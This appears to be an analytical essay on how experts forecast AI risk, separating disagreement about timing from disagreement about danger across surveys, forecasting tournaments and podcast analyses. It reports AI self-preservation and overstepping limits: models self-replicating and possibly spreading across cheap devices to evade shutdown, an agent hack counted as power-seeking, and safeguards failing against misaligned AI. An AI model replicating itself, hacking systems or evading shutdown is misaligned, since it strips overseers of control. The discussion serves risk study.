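The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed, so we can't infer from the size of the gap how far apart experts are in general. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. With so few people, chance could explain much of the ranking of the questions.

Participants' conditional forecasts were not very stable. The organisers asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The worried group's median answer was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, where individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The 17% median was lower than the group's forecast without any such incidents. Worried participants also tended to say that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, yet some lowered them during the study because policymakers were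 paying attention.

Vague outcomes make it particularly hard to separate timing from danger. If the question is whether AI will resist being shut down, a sceptic may picture a harmless technicality while a worried person pictures a system holding out against a government. They will give very different conditional forecasts and appear to disagree about danger, even if they would react the same way to the same event. The METR question has this weakness too. An AI might count as avoiding shutdown if it rents servers from several companies, so that copies survive when one is switched off, or if it breaks into secure computing centres, which is much more impressive.

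### The 2030 questions so far

Most of the 2030 questions can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at the deadline. The first results will therefore make AI look more surprising than the full set will.

The METR question is still open, but the evidence now points more towards yes. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. Smaller models could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models kept improving at their usual rate, they would catch up by the end of the year. Zhou and Freeman warn that such a model might spread slowly across cheap devices such as Android TV boxes, with no central point for shutting it down.

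This bears on replication and suggests one way to avoid shutdown. But the test was simplified rather than run in "the wild", and a yes also requires METR or a similar project to reach a conclusion about all three abilities. METR's president discussed real incidents, including the Hugging Face hack, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Evidence that agents have broken into other systems doesn't by itself show that they can sustain and defend copies of themselves. Still, the sceptics' 1% forecast of a yes now looks much too low. If the answer is yes, the median sceptic's conditional forecast implies that the risk would rise tenfold, to 1%.

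The Hugging Face hack is also relevant to a question about whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it sought power. The worried group had put the chance at 30% and the sceptics at 5%. The hack appears to count as power-seeking, because the organisers' list of such behaviour includes autonomous hacking. But ending a test or fixing the test environment probably wouldn't count as trying to disable the system.

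AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, so the question "AI solving novel math problems" has resolved as yes, at least in substance. The sceptics had put the chance of this at 20% and the worried group at 10%. Neither group expected it to matter much. Their median estimates of the chance of catastrophe given a yes were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried group. The questions about cyberattacks and average US economic growth can't be fully settled until the end of the decade.

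According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament now have answers. On four tests of AI, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the experts 8.6%.

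Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters from that tournament, so these misses are a reason to doubt their late dates, but they are much weaker evidence about danger. The tournament's 38 questions also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Across all of them, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy barely correlated with how much long-term risk they saw.

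## Forecasts of the effects once capability is held fixed

In the debate between worried experts and sceptics, a sceptic could accept an alarming milestone and still picture weaker AI than a worried participant did. In a stricter design, researchers specify in detail what AI can do by a given date, then ask how likely that is and what would follow if it happened. The first answer reflects views on timing, mixed with some doubt about feasibility, and the second reflects views on consequences. Two people who disagree only about timing should therefore give the same second answer.

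In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) applied this design to growth, jobs and wealth in the United States. These outcomes do not measure danger in the sense of serious harm, but the study includes a calculation that separates disagreement about the pace of AI from disagreement about its effects.

### Three levels of AI in 2030

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 people working on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The results below combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts". Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only about 3% completed the survey, and just two of the economists came from the list of well-known ones. Participating economists were younger and more often European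 than those invited, so the main results give more weight to under-represented kinds of economist.

Participants read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student, do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere people can, and automated laboratories can make rapid advances in solar cells.
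- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could match a person on cost and reliability. The descriptions covered what AI could do, leaving participants to judge how quickly people would use it. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%, and the public 18.1%.

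### What they expected to follow

The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2050, first with no scenario assumed and then assuming rapid progress by 2030. Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in GDP | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
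| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

These changes are large but have precedents. US growth averaged 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth held about 80% of wealth in the late 1930s. No group forecast growth near the 30% a year that some economists have discussed. The economists forecast that labor force participation would be 4.2 percentage points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress, which Karger and colleagues translate into roughly 10 million lost jobs.

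The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that people take a long time to adopt a technology. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

Their medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full forecasts for labor force participation in 2050 after rapid progress, the middle 80% of the combined distribution ran from about 45% to 65%. At the low end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

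### A decomposition with two people

Karger and colleagues divide the variance into four parts and explain the decomposition with two invented forecasters, treating slow and moderate progress as a single scenario.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if slow or moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

A and B are also unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points if progress is rapid and 0.6 if it isn't.

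To pool their forecasts, we give each person equal weight. The pooled chance of rapid progress is 25%. Average growth in the rapid scenario is 7.6%, which is closer to A's figure than to B's because A contributes four-fifths of the probability of that scenario. In the other scenario the average is 2.24%, so the gap between the two is 5.36 points. The variance of the pooled forecast is about 6.05, and it divides as follows:

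- Disagreement about pace is the variance of their chances of rapid progress times the square of the gap: 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65, or 11% of the total.
- Disagreement about effects is how far their growth forecasts differ within a scenario: 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19, or 3%.
- Each person's own uncertainty about pace is (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 2 × 5.36² = 4.74, or 78%.
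- Each person's own uncertainty about effects is 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47, or 8%.

Most of the variance comes from uncertainty that A and B each have, which doesn't explain why they disagree. Pace accounts for more than three-quarters of the variance that comes from the two kinds of disagreement.

### The economists' actual disagreement

The real forecasts gave the opposite result. These are the shares of variance for the economists:

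| | Disagreement about pace | Disagreement about effects | Own uncertainty about pace | Own uncertainty about effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 0.3% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 0.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 75.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 0.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 85.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 0.2% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 56.7% |
| Wealth of richest 10%, 2030 | 0.5% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 80.1% |
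| Wealth of richest 10%, 2050 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 79.0% |

In their forecasts of growth in 2030, the economists disagree roughly fifty times as much about AI's effects as about its pace of progress. The AI experts, the superforecasters and the public show the same pattern. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Tom Cunningham's 2025 claim that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

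Disagreement about pace could hardly have explained much of the variance, which makes the ratio of fifty less impressive than it looks. The average economist's growth forecast for 2030 is only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. The economists would have disagreed about pace as much as possible if about one in seven had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain it wouldn't happen. Even then, with the same average forecast for each scenario, disagreement about pace would have explained only about 5% of the variance. Much of the result therefore comes from the economists' shared view that rapid AI progress would not transform growth by 2030. The same disagreement about pace would matter far more among people who expected rapid progress to multiply growth tenfold.

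The calculation also combines slow and moderate progress. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, it counts the resulting difference in growth as a disagreement about effects rather than pace. This error is probably small. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. If their split between the two varies with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, as the published quartiles suggest, this disagreement makes up a little over 1% of the variance. Reclassifying it would still leave disagreement about effects about ten times as large as disagreement about pace.

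A more serious problem is that "effects" includes all disagreement except that over the chance of each scenario. For participation in 2050, 32.2 of the 39.7 points of disagreement come from the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may differ over ageing or immigration as much as over AI. For growth in 2030, those scenarios account for 10.5 of the 16.1 points. The study's abstract attributes the disagreement to beliefs about "highly capable AI systems", which account for only part of it. But the economists do disagree more when they assume such systems. The standard deviation of their average growth forecasts for 2030 works out at about one percentage point with rapid progress and half a point without it.

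People may also have imagined different AI under the same label. The written explanations suggest that those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, so Karger and colleagues doubt that this explains much. They also had to drop forecasts that were mathematically inconsistent. (The main text says this removed 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, while the appendix has 6% to 16%.)

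Members of the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and their answers support the main result. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the original sample, but had the same overall growth forecast for 2030, 2.5%. If beliefs about pace strongly affected economists' forecasts, the panel's economists should have expected more growth. This isn't a clean test, because the two groups contained different people, but it doesn't depend on the decomposition's assumptions.

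So we can be fairly confident that economists' forecasts differ mainly for reasons other than how fast they expect AI to advance up to 2030. The study is weaker evidence against Cunningham's view of the wider debate because, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, some people in the industry may expect AI well beyond the rapid scenario, and the sample may have included few of them.

### Similar forecasts, different policies

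Participants also considered six policies for the United States. The table shows how many would adopt each one with at most minor changes.

| Policy | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers displaced by automation | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance for them | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| A large federal programme to speed up AI research | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% |
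| A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The public was about four times as likely as the economists to support guaranteed jobs, although the two groups' economic forecasts were close. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.4% and 2.5%.

The economists' support didn't closely follow their own predictions either. They expected guaranteed jobs to raise participation more than any other policy, yet liked that policy least. Most favoured better unemployment insurance, which they expected to have no effect on growth or participation. Some saw it as a way to keep society stable. Karger and colleagues asked about support without assuming a scenario, so the answers don't show whether economists would accept broader measures if AI advanced rapidly. Many participants did think rapid progress would make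 such measures more likely to pass.

### What automated AI research would lead to

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot on a question closer to the debate about danger, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters what would happen if AI could do AI research. All the experts had some experience of forecasting AI, but only one had a doctorate in computer science.

The pilot divided the path from capability to harm into two steps. In the first, AI that matches top researchers at least triples the pace of progress. In the second, progress that fast has extreme effects on society.

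Progress here means growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need half as much to get the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Threefold acceleration would mean that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

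| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at open-ended research projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Chance of each extreme event | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

The assumption about month-long projects removed most of the disagreement over acceleration, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their forecast. Assuming that AI would beat people at day-long research tasks had little effect, since many participants already expected that by 2027. The groups disagreed more when they assumed that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts making forecasts thought acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

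When the two groups assumed acceleration, both raised their forecasts of extreme events by similar factors, so the superforecasters' figures remained very low. The gap between the groups persisted even when they assumed tenfold acceleration.

The assumption didn't fully fix capability, so some of the remaining gap may reflect disagreement about how capable the AI would be rather than about its consequences. According to METR, the experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI existed, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. The events were also an odd mixture, including both a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of world energy consumption within a year, which could be a sign of prosperity. There were 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different.

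### Which LEAP questions assumed a scenario

LEAP's Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered danger directly. Some of its questions assumed slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 and others assumed nothing, so the answers don't all measure the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

| Question | Scenario assumed | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
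| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | Slow | 2% |
| The same | Rapid | 10% |
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 | None | 62% |
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | Slow | $46 billion |
| The same | Rapid | $70 billion |
| At least four of the ten largest economies are authoritarian by 2040 (now two) | Rapid | About 25% |
| The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | None | 50% |

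A catastrophe here means more than a tenth of the world's population dying within five years. The experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. For a catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 1% and 0.08%.

If two people accept the median expert's figures of 2% and 10%, disagreement about pace can make their totals differ by at most a factor of five. They would differ that much only if one were certain that progress will be slow until 2030 and the other were certain that it will be rapid, so most real pairs would differ by less. The worried and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of 167 (on a narrower definition of catastrophe), so most of that gap must have another source.

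But these forecasts are conditional on the pace of progress until 2030, not on AI's capability when the harm occurs. In the slow scenario, AI may still surpass people in 2045 and cause a catastrophe in 2060. The 2% includes that possibility, so the factor of five probably understates how much the experts think capability matters.

The question about a smaller harmful event doesn't separate timing from danger at all. A panellist might answer 62% because they expect superhuman AI by 2035, or because they expect today's kind of AI to bring down a power grid. The panellists most often mentioned errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, and neither requires AGI. The superforecasters put the chance of such an event at 70%, higher than the experts did, so those who give very low figures for extinction evidently don't think AI is harmless. The public put the chance at 35%.

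### Low risk because AI is weak

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI the company already has. Its section on misalignment, which is AI acting on aims its developers didn't intend, makes separate claims about what the models can do and how they behave. It says the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing). It also says that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

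METR reviewed the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or Anthropic's training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

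The risk of an AI catastrophe can be low because AI is unable to cause one, or because an AI that could cause one would be unlikely to try or to get past safeguards. The difference between these cases appears only when AI improves. We calculate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that an AI is able to cause a catastrophe, that it would try to if it could, and that safeguards would then fail. The figures below are invented.

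| | Able to | Would try | Safeguards fail | Risk | Risk if ability rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but badly aligned AI | 2% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Strong but well-aligned AI | 50% | 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A reader given only the 0.5% risk figure can't tell which row applies. METR's judgment is closer to the first row because the low risk depends mainly on the model's limited ability, so it provides little reassurance about the next model. People on either side of the debate about advanced AI could accept this judgment, since someone who thinks today's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe can still expect stronger ones to be either lethal or safe.

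The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which covers the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, so the limits on ability may not last.

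### From growth and jobs to extinction

As in economics, people seem to disagree a great deal about danger even after accepting the same description of progress. The economists disagreed about growth, and the participants in the METR pilot and the adversarial collaboration disagreed about extreme events. But the disagreements differ in size. With rapid progress assumed, the economists' and AI experts' median forecasts of growth in 2050 differ by a factor of 1.5, whereas the two groups in the METR pilot differed by a factor of more than 36 on every extreme event.

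The economists' reasons for expecting limited growth don't apply well to catastrophe either. Slow adoption limits growth because GDP depends on millions of businesses changing how they work, but a catastrophe might need only one AI, perhaps one its developer has never released. An ageing population would slow growth without containing a dangerous AI, though a shortage of chips would slow both growth and the AI's spread.

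A person can forecast modest growth and still think AI is dangerous. A median leaves out unlikely disasters, so someone who sees a 5% chance of human extinction can give 3.5% as their median for growth. If progress is rapid, LEAP's experts expect moderate growth of 5% a year in advanced economies in 2050, and they see a 5% chance of a catastrophe by then. They also expect large benefits from rapid progress. In Wave 10, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress was rapid, and 1.65 million if it was slow.

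The variance decomposition would also be misleading if researchers applied it directly to extinction. Suppose one person gives extinction a 0.1% chance and another gives it 9.9%. Their average is 5%, and a yes-or-no event with a 5% chance has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Their disagreement accounts for 0.049² = 0.0024 of this, or about 5%, although one of them thinks extinction is 99 times as likely as the other does. The remaining 95% would count as their own uncertainty. Comparing the logarithms of their probabilities would avoid this problem.

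## What divides the arguments people give

A forecast doesn't show the reasoning behind it. When people explain their views on advanced AI in articles, surveys and interviews, they often answer one question, such as when it will arrive, and use the answer to draw a conclusion about another.

### "Not soon, so not dangerous"

In 2016, Oren Etzioni gave AAAI Fellows Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked them one question, quoted in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Most of those who replied expected it in more than 25 years or never. Only 7.5% expected it sooner, and none expected it within 10 years.

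*MIT Technology Review* published Etzioni's article on the survey results under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", although the survey had no question about a threat.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell, a computer scientist, had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. By Etzioni's reasoning, that answer placed him among the experts who saw no threat, although Russell regards AI as a possible existential risk. The argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explicitly doesn't depend on an early date either, and he thought the dates in his own surveys gave too little weight to a late arrival.

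Dafoe and Russell cite Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as evidence about danger. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. "Bad" covers much milder outcomes than an existential catastrophe, so we can't conclude that half of them feared extinction. Dafoe and Russell stretch Etzioni's data in one place, when they suggest that the headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable", because a person can expect something to happen eventually without thinking that nothing could prevent it.

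Etzioni answered in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, defended his survey as unique data, and said that time would settle the remaining differences. In an interview with Inverse, he called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more, so his dispute with Dafoe and Russell is partly about urgency.

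AI that arrives in 2080 can't cause a catastrophe in 2050. But whether work on the problem can wait also depends on how long the work will take. Suppose it takes 20 years to learn how to control superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence in 40 years might think they could wait 20 years before starting. But if they also see a 10% chance that it arrives in 25 years, waiting more than five years means accepting a 10% chance of being unprepared.

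People also make the opposite mistake and take a warning about danger as a prediction about dates. In 2023 many scientists and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) writes in *VET* that some of them may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, but that headlines implied extinction might be near.

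### "Too dreadful, so not possible"

In his paper on whether machines can think, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) expected some people to doubt that they can because the prospect seemed dangerous. He named this objection "Heads in the Sand". In it, the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should "hope and believe that they cannot do so."

Turing thought that people seldom put the argument so openly, but that it affected most of those who considered the subject. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and that if humans are necessarily superior, they can't lose their "commanding position". He suspected that intellectuals felt this most strongly because they value the power of thinking more than others do. He didn't think the argument needed refuting. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, and that people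 might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

The harm an outcome would cause is not evidence about whether engineers can produce it. People may delay or ban a technology because they fear it, but that doesn't make it impossible to build.

Turing named nobody who reasoned this way, so he was attributing a motive that nobody had stated. Such claims are hard to test because people usually give some other reason for their view. Turing linked this motive to the popularity of the theological argument that thinking requires an immortal soul, which only humans have. He still answered that argument separately, by asking why God could not give a soul to a machine, rather than treating the motive as a refutation.

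Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would be able to imitate a person in conversation so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which was which after five minutes of questions. People could check this feasibility claim because it specifies the ability, the test and the date, and it doesn't depend on how Turing felt about the result.

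### "Danger talk is marketing, so the capability isn't real"

An essay in Undark gives a careful version of the marketing argument, suggesting that people who work on AI might describe it as an existential risk partly because this makes the technology sound enormously powerful and their own work important. The essay calls doomsaying "great marketing", since businesses and governments that believe in AI's power will fear being left behind. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. Tobacco executives responded to evidence against smoking in the 1950s by asking for more research, and the AI industry, Kayser-Bril argues, "floods the zone with potential future risks".

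Both arguments are about why people in the industry talk as they do. Either could be right whether AI is as powerful as its makers say or much weaker. So the fact that company leaders benefit from the warnings doesn't show that the capability they warn about is unreal.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the charge of fear-mongering on the website for their 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they argue that executives' motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. An executive can exploit talk of danger to promote a product that really is dangerous, so Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to judge the arguments about AI's goals and abilities instead.

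The reply is right about the machines, but an executive's motives affect how much a reader should learn from their testimony. Suppose that before hearing what company leaders think, a reader sees a 30% chance that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity.

| Chance that leaders warn, if the capability is real | Chance that leaders warn, if it isn't | Reader's estimate after a warning |
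|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 90% | 60% | 39% |
| 60% | 90% | 22% |

If leaders would issue the same warnings whether or not the capability was real, the reader's estimate should stay at 30%. It should fall only if leaders are more likely to warn when the capability is unreal, as might be true of a company that has little else to sell. Anyone who argues that the capability is unreal because the warnings are marketing has to defend that stronger claim about motives. They also have to explain why Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, puts the chance of doom at 0%, and why the heads of Microsoft and Meta have also played down the danger.

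Readers can now check much of the evidence about AI capability without trusting whoever reported it. For example, a reader who distrusts OpenAI can still run a proof through the proof checker Lean.

Other critics say talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* associates this kind of criticism with the researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg. This claim is about attention, so a person could accept it whatever they believe about whether advanced AI is feasible, when it will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

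### What 111 experts agreed with

Field based his survey on objections that researchers had raised. In 2022 Vael Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk to about 100 AI experts in interviews and asked for their views. Field used the language model Claude to extract the objections from 42 of these interviews, then rewrote the most common ones as nine statements. He classified them using an adapted version of Yampolskiy's list of objections, which separates doubts about whether the problem is a priority from technical doubts.

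These categories don't match feasibility, timing and danger. The last column of the table shows how the statements would fit them.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Field's category | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | Priority | Timing and priority |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | Priority | Danger |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | Technical | Feasibility by present methods |
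| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | Technical | Danger |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Technical | Danger |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | Technical | Danger |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | None | Priority |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 57% | Other | Values |
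| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | Other | The cost of safety work |

The first statement mixes timing with priority, so the 42% doesn't measure how many experts expect AGI to arrive late. Someone who expects it in 2045 could agree if they think twenty years is plenty of time, while someone who shares Russell's view of distant dangers would disagree whatever date they expected. This mixture also helps explain how 77% could say researchers should be concerned. An expert may see no need to worry about AGI personally but still want the people who build AI to think about catastrophe.

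None of the nine statements required respondents to give a date, and Field's "timelines" record how soon people want AGI, on a scale from "never" to "as fast as possible", so someone who expects AGI in 2028 and dreads it would answer "never".

How soon respondents wanted AGI was closely related to their beliefs about controlling AI. On Field's five-point scale, those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AI, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. One would expect this if people decide how soon they want AGI partly by judging how dangerous it would be.

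Field found two clusters of belief. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who think AI will have no goals of its own also tend to think that they can switch it off and that others overstate the risks. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation also tend to want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. Most of these beliefs are about danger, so the clusters suggest that experts disagree about what AI will do as well as when it will arrive. But the survey had no clean question about expected dates, so dates couldn't have formed a cluster of their own.

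The clusters are groups of statements, not of people. Field connected two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant, and he displayed the statements with the strongest connections. Such correlations could appear whether experts fell into two camps or were spread evenly between two extremes.

The professions also differed on whether existing methods can produce AGI. Safety researchers rated that claim 3.57 on average, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. All nine published averages for the safety researchers match a whole number of sevenths, so the group probably had only seven members, even fewer than its share of the sample suggests.

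Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from real disagreement. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off. Among the rest, 41% did. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the belief. (Field's abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. According to his results, 21% knew it at least fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it.)

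It is also unclear whether familiarity with safety arguments causes worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field asked respondents to read one of four texts, including an excerpt by Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention AGI, and then rate the statements again. He found no clear effect, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of the effect of familiarity, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views.

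Some written answers mix up feasibility and danger. When Field asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk from AI, one expert answered about feasibility: "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another said that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about large language models, an assumption the first expert may have made.

Field acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part, and the low response rate makes this hard to rule out.

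### Arguments on a podcast

Surveys restrict people to statements that somebody else wrote. In *Why They Disagree*, which they revised in September 2026, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong analyse what people said at length in their own words. Their material is the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They covered all but two of its first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, and used three language models to do the analysis:

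1. DeepSeek and Claude separately summarise what each guest says about the risks and effects of AI. GPT-4.1 compares the summaries with the transcript and combines them. The models divide the work in the same way at each later step.
2. The models extract each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest left unstated. They label every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment.
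3. On each topic, the models pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and ask whether one person could hold both. If so, the pair doesn't count as a disagreement.
4. For the remaining pairs, the models find the premises that conflict. A conflict is a "root" if settling the other conflicts wouldn't make it disappear.

On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Koçak and her colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of these as real disagreements, with 12,761 roots in total.

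| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgments | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions (the remainder) | about 4% | about 5.5% |

The last column shows how often each type of premise would appear among the roots if every type were equally likely to cause a disagreement. Forecasts appear more than twice as often as that, and current facts about half as often. Guests state many facts, but their opponents usually accept them.

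LeCun and Yampolskiy show how the comparison works. The models found 15 premises in LeCun's argument that people can manage the catastrophic risks, and eight in Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can guarantee permanent control. Of these 23 premises, 12 are facts (52%), seven are causal claims (30%), three are forecasts (13%) and one is a definition (4%). The two arguments conflict at seven points, but only three are roots:

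- A forecast: LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, while Yampolskiy expects AI to keep improving and eventually modify itself.
- A causal claim: LeCun thinks that good AIs can be used against rogue ones, while Yampolskiy thinks that an existential failure allows no second chance.
- A fact: LeCun says that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, while Yampolskiy again says that there would be no second chance.

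Each type makes up a third of the roots. For this pair, forecasts are over-represented by 20 percentage points and facts under-represented by 19.

The forecast is a doubtful example of a conflict, because a person could believe both that AI will improve gradually and that it will eventually modify itself. The models treated the two claims as incompatible because they interpreted LeCun's as implying that people will stay in control. They then traced the other four conflicts back to this one, so a questionable judgment here can affect much of the result.

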